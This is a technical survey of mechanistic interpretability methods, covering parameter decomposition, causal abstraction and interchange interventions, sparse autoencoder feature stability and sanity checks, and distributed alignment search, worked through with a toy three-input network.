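Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe two methods from 2025 that led to theirs. Attribution-based parameter decomposition was the original version, and stochastic parameter decomposition made it more scalable. The stochastic method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder:

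W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ reads one direction of the layer's input (v) and writes to one direction of its output (u). There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, because the layer may implement more mechanisms than it has dimensions. The variables of the explanation are these terms and how strongly each one acts on a given input.

Training also produces a function that assigns each piece a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on every token. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount, even to zero. A penalty on g pushes the method to use as few pieces as possible.

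Ablating any combination of the unimportant pieces must preserve the output, which is stricter than requiring this only when all of them are ablated together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant if we only tested them together. Ablating either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so both are important under this method.

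The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), supplements random ablations with a search for the permitted ablations that damage the output most, and trains against those. It also adds a penalty that favors pieces that matter on few inputs.

In the three-input network, such a decomposition can miss what h computes. It needs one piece for the weights into h and one for the weights into y. On (1, 1, 1), shrinking either piece changes the output, so both are important. On the other seven inputs, neither is important, because y is already 0 and shrinking the weights can't raise it. The decomposition correctly shows that the two layers work together. But on (1, 1, 0) neither piece is important even though h computes a AND b, so the analyst still has to supply the meaning of h.

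Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back, and ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of these pieces, or 2.1%, mattered at each token.

A model using only the important pieces had a prediction loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training, so the gap is larger than it looks. Using all the pieces except the remainder Δ gave a loss of 2.72, so most of the increase in loss came from leaving pieces out, not from the pieces failing to add up to the weights.

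The decomposition was also robust only to a limited search for harmful ablations. The average divergence from the original network's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but their argument does not establish how much robustness is enough.

VPD increased loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each method replaced all four MLP layers. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and evaluated both methods on matched objectives, though VPD adapted better to objectives it had not been trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that VPD is more accurate in general.

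A stronger reason to choose this form of model is that its pieces are parts of the network itself. The researchers used them to edit by hand how the network predicts emotions. They also found pieces of the attention layers that span several heads, and could study how these interact to direct attention, whereas attribution graphs treat the attention pattern as fixed. However, this form has been used less on large networks, and training it takes a lot of compute because each step runs the network under several sets of ablations.

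### Starting with a location or a hypothesis

When building a circuit, attribution graph or weight decomposition, the analyst first finds which parts of the network matter and then interprets them. With a high-level algorithm, the analyst starts by proposing what the network computes and then looks for that computation in the network.

Testing candidate algorithms can rule them out, but it can't reveal an algorithm that nobody proposed. For addition, Pîslar and colleagues tested only exact sums, such as X + Y, because those are the steps a person would think of. Ameisen and colleagues started without a candidate algorithm and found that Haiku combined an approximate sum with an exact last digit. If GPT-2 did something similar with three numbers, none of Pîslar and colleagues' models would describe it fully, which might be why none fit the middle layers. This is only a possibility, because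 the networks and tasks differ.

Starting with a location is risky because researchers can find a plausible story for almost any set of active features. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they looked only at example texts. They labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the labels by testing the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every possible input for a feature about harmful requests, for example.

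It often makes sense to use both an attribution graph and a high-level algorithm. An analyst can use the graph to form a hypothesis, write it as an algorithm, and test that on new inputs. The algorithm makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, which a labelled graph often doesn't do.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

More detail usually reduces the error, until the explanation is just the network again. One way to decide how much detail to include is to choose the explanation with the smallest total description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to correct its mistakes.

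On the 64 swaps of h in the three-input network, Model 1 (a AND b first) makes no mistakes, Model 2 (b AND c first) makes 12, and the rule "always 0" makes 8. Specifying which 12 swaps Model 2 gets wrong takes about 42 bits, because there are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 swaps from 64. Specifying the 8 that "always 0" gets wrong takes about 32 bits. (These figures ignore the few bits needed to state the number of mistakes.) Model 1 is therefore a better explanation than "always 0" if describing it takes less than 32 bits more than describing "always 0". Model 2 is a worse explanation than "always 0" because it takes longer to state and makes more mistakes.

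The total length of the corrections grows with the number of queries, while the explanation stays the same length. A detailed model that isn't worthwhile for 64 queries may therefore be worthwhile for 64,000.

The length of a model's description depends on the language used. Someone with a word for "majority vote" can describe a majority-vote network more briefly than someone who has to build it from AND and OR. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when comparing methods, because a component in their method affects a single matrix, while a cross-layer transcoder's feature can write to many layers. They therefore counted complexity in three ways. Even in a fixed language, several circuits may tie for shortest.

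Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also treat explanation as a kind of compression, but not every kind. A zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand. They want the explanation to help a person understand how the network generalises to new inputs. (A companion paper of theirs assesses interpretability methods by explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another.)

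They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal and falsifiable explanations, so brevity alone isn't enough. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. For example, all three models of the three-input network are behaviourally faithful on the eight ordinary inputs, but only Model 1 has an intermediate step that matches the network's.

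But their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness is too weak. It requires only that intermediate activations be close to the network's own on the chosen inputs. A corrected replacement network meets this requirement perfectly on its prompt, because the error nodes make every activation match, but it can still respond differently from the original network when perturbed. The definition would have to cover interventions as well to rule this out.

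### Different models for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. In the second case, a single model is the wrong form. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the inputs on which an algorithm holds exactly. It treated 1,000 examples of a logical-inference task as points, joined two points if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and found the largest group in which every pair was joined. One failed swap is enough to exclude a pair, which Pîslar and colleagues consider too rigid.

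Their alternative combines several algorithms and lets some swaps fail. The analyst sets a minimum IIA, and then:

1. For each candidate algorithm, score every pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with the others, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average score stays above the minimum.
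3. Give the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps.

An explanation's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A stronger explanation covers more inputs, so it has more chances to be wrong.

Pîslar and colleagues tested this on layer 7 of the addition network, where combinations covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was high. They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as NOT((NOT X) AND Y), with 64 possible inputs, and examined layer 10. At a required IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs. One combination used the operator applied directly to X ("NOT" or no change) for some inputs and the result of applying it for others, and covered 75%. Another paired that operator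 with a variable from an alternative solution based on De Morgan's laws, and covered 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the method chooses the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed. In the three-input network, for example, Model 2 passes every swap among five of the eight inputs: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). It passes because a AND b is false on all five, as is b AND c, so the swaps never change anything.

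Model 3 (a AND c first) passes every swap between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), because b and c are both 1 in these inputs, so a AND c equals a AND b. Combined, the two wrong models therefore explain seven of the eight inputs, or 87.5%, with an IIA of 100%. The mistake would be clear if Model 1 were also a candidate, because it explains all eight, but in a large network the right model may not be among the candidates.

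The score also excludes swaps between groups. In Pîslar and colleagues' definition, an algorithm's variables have no value on inputs that belong to another algorithm, so the combined model makes no useful prediction when the base and source inputs come from different groups. In the example, these excluded swaps are exactly the ones that expose the flaws in Models 2 and 3.

A combination of algorithms is more convincing if a short rule decides which one applies. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once when X is above 6. An analyst could check such a rule on inputs left out of the search. However, their procedure doesn't require a rule. Without one, recording whether each of the 64 logical inputs is assigned to the first algorithm, the second, or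 the trivial model takes about 101 bits, which should be counted in the description length along with the algorithms themselves.

### Which form suits which purpose

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose, along with the error that the analyst should report.

| Purpose | Form | Error to report |
|---|---|---|
| Find which components a behaviour depends on | Circuit | Difference from the full network, input by input, for each ablation method |
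| Explore how a network produced one particular output | Attribution graph | Influence from error nodes, and results of perturbing the original network |
| Test whether a network computes a specific quantity | High-level algorithm | IIA compared with a trivial baseline |
| Describe a network that seems to use several methods | Combined high-level algorithms | Share of inputs covered at a stated IIA, checked on new inputs |
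| Edit the weights, or explain how attention works across several heads | Weight decomposition | Loss when using only the important pieces, under random and adversarial ablation |

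## Choosing the units that serve as variables

Any explanation requires the analyst to choose which quantities inside the network to treat as variables. The three-input network has one internal activation, so h was the only candidate. In a language model, the candidates range from the output of a whole layer to a weighted sum of a few neurons. A causal model that uses the wrong variables can fail its tests even if its algorithm is right.

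Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare the candidates as mediators, a term from causal analysis for variables on the path between a cause and its effect. The usual measure of a mediator is its indirect effect, the change in some output score when the experimenter replaces the mediator's normal value with another one:

indirect effect = score on the normal run − score with the mediator set to the other value

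Setting h to 0 on the input (1, 1, 1) gives an indirect effect of 1 − 0 = 1. On (1, 1, 0) the same change has no effect, because c is 0 and the output is 0 anyway.

The table compares the main candidates, from coarse to fine.

| Unit | How many there are | Does finding it take labels or a hypothesis? | Difficulty when intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Usually dozens | No | Changes many things at once |
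| Attention head | Dozens to thousands | No | One head may do several jobs, and other heads may compensate |
| Neuron | Thousands or more | No | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
| Set of neurons | 2ⁿ for n neurons | No, but there are too many to try | Often mixes even more concepts |
| Subspace (a group of directions) | Infinitely many | Usually | The search may overfit the hypothesis |
| SAE feature | As many as the analyst chooses | Not to find it, but someone has to name it | May not be a unit that the network uses |

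Layer outputs are a good place to start because even a slow method can test all of them, but they reveal little about how the network stores information. Attention heads are smaller units, but a head can be important even if ablating it has little effect. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which other heads took over after one was ablated.

A variable could be a set of neurons instead of a single neuron, but there are too many sets to search them all. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which gives about 10²³¹ possible sets. Even a complete search could miss the right variable, because a concept can lie along a direction that mixes many neurons, as in the AND network whose hidden units held the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Some concepts need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which language models can represent as a circle in a two-dimensional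 subspace.

Nobody can test every direction, so the analyst needs a way to search. A supervised search looks for directions that represent a chosen concept, which works only if the network uses that concept. Researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello first looked for variables recording which squares held black and white pieces. Later work found that the network tracks "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so the labels on the pieces swap every turn. An unsupervised search, such as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), doesn't need a concept in advance, but the network may not use the directions this finds.

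Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing units to fit the purpose of the analysis. Neurons, attention heads or layers are enough for finding where in the network something happens. Subspaces are suited to testing a specific hypothesis, and SAE features are a reasonable place to start when there is no hypothesis to test.

*MIB*, an interpretability benchmark, has since compared some of these units on the same tasks. Each method must find the parts of an activation vector that carry a given variable from a high-level model, and is scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Directions found by supervised search scored highest, and SAE features scored no better than neurons.

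The supervised search had an advantage because it trained on swaps like the ones in the test, while the SAEs trained without any information about the task. The SAEs' tie with neurons is a more serious failing, because SAEs are trained to avoid the faults of neurons. But Mueller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ablating SAE features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons. If someone already has a hypothesis, searching for its variable directly is probably better. Without a hypothesis, how SAE training arrives at its features matters a great deal.

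### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its features

An SAE reads an activation vector x, converts it to a long list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets many of the entries of f to zero and makes the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training adjusts both matrices W and both offsets b over millions of activation vectors to reduce

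loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises having many active features, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some designs add a third term that revives features that have stopped firing. In the original design, S(f) is the sum of the feature activations, and each direction has length 1. Without that length restriction, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. TopK, a newer design, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

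The penalty affects which variables appear. Suppose a feature should contribute an amount a along a direction at right angles to the others. Giving it an activation t adds (a − t)² + λt to the loss, which is lowest at t = a − λ/2, or at t = 0 once λ reaches 2a. With a = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the feature gets an activation of 0.2. With λ = 0.6, its activation is 0, so the variable disappears even though the network is the same.

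Dictionary size, the number of features available, can also change what each feature represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

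Suppose the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly. The six-feature dictionary uses two feature activations of 1, with a penalty of 2λ, while the nine-feature dictionary uses one feature activation of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. So with nine features available, training lowers the loss by dropping "blue" and "square" as separate variables.

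Whether that is a mistake depends on whether later layers use colour and shape separately. Training an SAE can't settle this, because its loss includes only x and its reconstruction.

### Larger dictionaries don't converge on one list

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call this set of features canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and made up of features that don't split any further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

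Researchers tested for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked some of that feature's information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the features by their cosine similarity to the nearest match in the smaller dictionary (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). In GPT-2, adding features with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error.

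By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. So the smaller dictionary was missing information. Reconstruction kept improving up to the largest dictionary, with no sign that the list of features was complete.

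The other test was whether features could be split into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions in one of their SAEs and trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild them from 2,304 new directions, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. A language model shown the labels of a feature's pieces picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

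These results are strong evidence against a single correct dictionary size, but weaker evidence about the network's own units. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its own size is arbitrary. It also made some odd splits, such as dividing "Android operating system" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. This split might reflect which words occur together in text, and the experiment didn't test whether the network computes with the pieces. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

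### Changing only the random seed

Fixing the dictionary size doesn't make the features unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

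Features have no natural order, so feature 17 in one dictionary might correspond to feature 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They did this twice, once with the encoder's vectors (which determine when a feature fires) and once with the decoder's (which determine what it adds). They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

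Only 42% of features passed. Even with seven more seeds, on average about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that doesn't. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two seeds of a 131,000-feature dictionary shared only 30% of their features.

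Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with the original penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries.

The unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose used a test called detection scoring, in which a language model writes a label for each feature and then uses that label to identify new texts that activate the feature. One feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words, so someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have thought of this variable.

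Matching can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Features in that collection may seem to persist across layers partly because the SAEs shared a starting point.

### Readable features without learned computation

Since a label can predict well when a feature fires, it is tempting to treat this as evidence that the network learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked by training SAEs on networks that had never learned anything. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained versions with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. (Comparisons with such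 null networks are useful for many kinds of explanation.)

In another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no feature could respond consistently to a word. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them. To score a label, they marked words in a text and asked the language model whether those words activated the feature, a test called fuzzing.

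On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in smaller models, where the random networks scored lower. The overlap probably occurs because random weights still pass along information about which word is present, and an SAE can recover it. For example, a feature that fires on "lion" is easy to label correctly in either network.

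However, features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while those in the random networks still responded to only one token or a few. So an accurate label shows when a feature fires, but not that training produced the corresponding variable.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random instead. One version had random directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, training could move each direction only while it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained these and ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. The partly random dictionaries came surprisingly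 close:

| Measure | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying for causal models because it comes from interventions. If edits work just as well with a partly random dictionary, a successful edit isn't enough to show that the features are the variables the network uses.

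The third version is only partly random, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the starting one, so training could still move it substantially towards something meaningful. The similar scores show that these measures are crude, not that the trained features are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs directly on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, almost all of them common features.

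The design that did best in the artificial test is also the one that Paulo and Belrose found less stable than the original design. These results don't contradict each other, because the test didn't include the original design. Still, an analyst shouldn't choose a design on stability alone.

### Learning the high-level variables from measurements

An SAE produces a list of features but not the causal arrows between them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level variables and the arrows together, without starting from a proposed algorithm.

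Their main assumption is that the low-level causal graph is low-rank. Suppose A is a table with a 1 wherever one activation directly affects another. The assumption is that

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

Here Q records which activations feed each of a few hidden factors, and R records which activations each factor feeds. The symbol ⋄ means that A has a 1 for each pair of activations linked by at least one factor. All the influence passes through these factors, and there are fewer of them than activations.

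The three-input network fits this description. It has five quantities (a, b, c, h and y), and two factors are enough. One links inputs a and b to output h, and the other links inputs h and c to output y.

To make the factors unique, Saulus and colleagues add an anchor assumption that each factor has at least one activation that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor feeds. The example also meets this condition, because a feeds only the first factor, which alone feeds h, and c feeds only the second, which alone feeds y. Given the table A, the method would therefore group a with b, as Model 1 does, instead of b with c.

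Under these assumptions, if the data come from such a factor model, the model over the factors alone is provably a causal abstraction of the model over activations, whatever the distribution of inputs. The table A then determines the factors, apart from the order in which they are listed. Their values can still be changed by any one-to-one recoding, such as storing "true" as 0. If each factor is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, only its scale and starting point remain undetermined.

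These theorems take A as given. Learning A from data requires also assuming faithfulness, which means that two quantities look independent in the data only when the causal graph implies it. Deterministic networks can violate this assumption. In the three-input network, a and b determine h, so once a and b are known, h adds no information about y, even though h directly causes y. An analyst with access to the network can test for this effect by setting h and observing y.

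The method worked fairly well on artificial data that met its assumptions. Saulus and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true factors, which averaged 0.83 over 13 settings where a perfect score was possible. In the six settings they tabulate, the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Random mixtures of the true factors still scored 0.64 to 0.70, so the weakest results are only slightly better than recovering the right information without separating it into the true factors.

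They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in the 96 hidden activations. A person would check whether the number is even and whether it is divisible by 3. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with evenness. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, and irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

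Comparing the factors with the network's answer is a harder test than comparing them with irrelevant concepts. If the numbers are evenly spread, a factor that merely copied the answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with evenness and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The correlation of 0.80 with evenness is therefore decent evidence of a variable for evenness. The correlation of 0.32 with divisibility by 3 is lower than a copy of the answer would get, so it is no evidence of a separate variable for divisibility by 3. The networks may also have used a shortcut that nobody checked for.

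The method is promising for small systems, but the theory assumes that the analyst knows the number of factors. Saulus and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether intervening on the learned factors changes a network's behaviour as predicted, which is the most important test for this purpose.

### Whether naming a variable is subjective

The factors in that experiment had no names, so the researchers interpreted them by comparing them with concepts they had already thought of. People label SAE features in much the same way. Some researchers conclude that choosing and naming variables is a subjective step that comes before causal inference and that no formal method can perform.

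Epidemiologists face a version of this problem when they ask whether obesity shortens lives. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, since surgery, exercise and illness can all reduce weight but have different effects on health. Likewise, the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful could mean that the model avoids false statements, or that it admits when it is unsure. These are different variables, and labeling a node "truthfulness" in a causal graph doesn't specify which one the node represents.

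Unsupervised methods still require the analyst to choose the training text and either the dictionary size and sparsity penalty or the number of factors. The analyst usually judges these choices by whether the results look sensible.

A label can be wrong, because it implies which inputs activate the unit. Suppose someone studies h using only inputs where c is 1. They see that h is active only on (1, 1, 1), so they label it "all three inputs are 1". This label implies that h is 0 on (1, 1, 0), but h is 1. The label "a AND b" is right on all eight inputs. Detection and fuzzing scores test labels for language model features in the same way, by measuring how well someone can use a label to predict which unseen texts or words activate the feature.

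That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Heap and colleagues' random networks show that predicting activations isn't enough. A name used in a causal model should also let us predict what happens after an intervention, as "a AND b" did for the swaps of h.

Some disagreements remain after both tests. A feature labelled "harmful request" might respond to any mention of weapons, and a "mentions weapons" label could apply to exactly the same texts in the sample. Testing which label is right requires texts that fit only one of them, such as a question about a museum's sword collection or a request for help with fraud. Someone then has to decide which of those requests are harmful, and reasonable people may disagree.

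The objection is right that the definition is a human choice, but whether a feature matches a fixed definition is an empirical question. Analysts can make the human judgment easier to check by publishing the written definition, having several people apply it to the same sample, and reporting how often they disagree. A language model with fixed instructions can do most of the labelling if people check a sample of its work.

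### A procedure for choosing SAE features

An analyst who has no hypothesis, and therefore starts from SAE features, can guard against the worst of these problems by combining the checks above:

1. Train several dictionaries on the same activations, with different random seeds and at least two sizes. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, for each of theirs, so six would take about three days.
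2. Match features between dictionaries of the same size, using both the encoder and the decoder vectors. Between sizes, allow one feature to correspond to several.
3. Use the features that recur as candidate variables, and keep a separate list of those that don't.
4. Label each candidate and write down what should happen when it changes. Then ablate it or swap its value in the original network, on inputs that played no part in choosing the label.
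5. Repeat the interventions with random directions, making changes of the same size, and with features from a partly random dictionary. A candidate should predict the results clearly better than these do.

The separate list matters because someone studying an unusual failure may need a rare feature. If rare features are hard to recover in real networks too, they will often be missing from some of the dictionaries, so selecting by recurrence would tend to leave them out. An analyst with a specific reason to suspect such a variable can take it to step 4 even if it appeared only once.

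Recurrence can also make a feature look like a unit of the network when it isn't one. Whatever the seed, the sparsity penalty is lower for a single "blue square" feature than for "blue" and "square" together, so the combined feature could appear in every large dictionary even if the network stores colour and shape separately. One test is to subtract the "blue square" direction from the "red square" direction and add the result, scaled to match, to the activations for a blue circle. If the network stores colour separately, it should then behave as it does for a red circle. If it stores each combination as its own unit, there is no reason to expect a change derived from squares to work on circles.

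## Matching a hypothesised variable to activations

An analyst who already has a hypothesis can skip the dictionary of features and search for the variable directly. In a language model, they might look for the part of a layer's activations that encodes the month in a question about dates. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023, which uses training to find the directions that encode the variable. Their first example was the AND network with rotated inputs.

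### How distributed alignment search works

The analyst picks a high-level model, one of its variables V, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations on each, h_base and h_source.
2. Rotate both vectors with an orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles.
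3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, then rotate back.
4. Let the network finish its run on the base from the altered activations.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model, setting V to its value on the source.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, so that the network's output moves closer to the high-level model's.

Only the k swapped directions affect the result, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses a shorter formula for steps 2 and 3:

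h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

R has k columns, one for each direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Rᵀh gives the position of h along those directions. Everything at right angles to them keeps its value from the base. The training objective is to minimise

loss(R) = sum over pairs of CE(network's output on the base after the swap, high-level model's output on the base with V set to its source value)

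CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer the high-level model predicts. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.

The rotated AND network has two hidden units, so when k = 1 the only thing to learn is an angle. Suppose V is the first input. At 0°, which means swapping the first hidden unit, the network matches the AND model on 15 of the 16 base–source pairs. At 20° it matches on all 16, as it does at any angle between about 14° and 23°. So even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on every possible pair doesn't determine the alignment exactly.

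Training fits only R, but R can have many free parameters. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space involves k(d − k) of them, which is 131,072 for a 256-dimensional subspace of the 768 activations in a layer of BERT, an early language model.

The analyst sets everything else: the high-level model, the layer, the token position, k, the pairs of inputs, and how the network's outputs correspond to the high-level model's. The objective tests only whether swapping the subspace changes the output correctly, and doesn't include a rule for reading V's value off the activations.

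### A perfect score for the wrong variable

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The natural algorithm computes the two equalities, then compares them.

They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons on this task. In the first layer, DAS found a subspace for each equality with an IIA of 1.00, using eight dimensions per variable. The best result from searching through groups of neurons was 0.60. In the second and third layers, the DAS scores with eight dimensions fell to 0.57 and 0.50, where 0.50 is chance. (These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.)

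In the other task, BERT decides whether one sentence implies a second that differs from it in one word. The proposed variables were whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, with 256 dimensions for each variable in layer 9.

However, Geiger and colleagues trained another rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words and found the identity of the first word there, with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace therefore held the two words separately rather than the relation between them. It had passed the first test because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The same check on hierarchical equality gave an IIA of 0.51, so in that network the subspace for w = x seemed to hold the equality itself.

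They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, whose accuracy on hierarchical equality was 50%. DAS failed on small networks, which they took as a sign that it cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the IIA rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16 numbers in the input, which suggests that with enough random activations to choose from, a rotation can find some that steer the output.

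### When the map can be any function

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the map can be any reversible function φ of a layer's activations. The experimenter applies φ, swaps some of the resulting numbers between base and source, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to return to ordinary activations.

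They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
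- The network gets the right answer on every input.

The second assumption can fail in networks that replace negative values with zero. It fails in the three-input network, where h is 0 on six of the eight inputs, so no map could align h with b AND c. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if the arithmetic is exact. The third assumption can fail in language models that cannot produce certain words, although this seems rare.

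A small change to the three-input network shows how the proof works. Give it an internal layer with three activations: h, a copy of c, and u = a + 2b + 4c. The output is still max(0, h + c − 1), so it ignores u. But u is different on each of the eight inputs, which now makes it possible to align the layer with Model 2, the wrong model that computes b AND c first:

1. Let φ turn the activations on each ordinary input into the code (u, u, u). Any one of the three numbers then identifies the input.
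2. Assign b AND c to the first number. This is legitimate, because the input determines b AND c.
3. Take (1, 0, 0) as the base, where u = 1, and (0, 1, 1) as the source, where u = 6. Swapping the first number gives the code (6, 1, 1).
4. No ordinary run has this code, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. Model 2 predicts 1 for this swap, so choose activations that make the output 1, such as h = 1 and c = 1.
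5. Do the same for the other 55 mixed codes, using a new value of u each time so that φ stays reversible.

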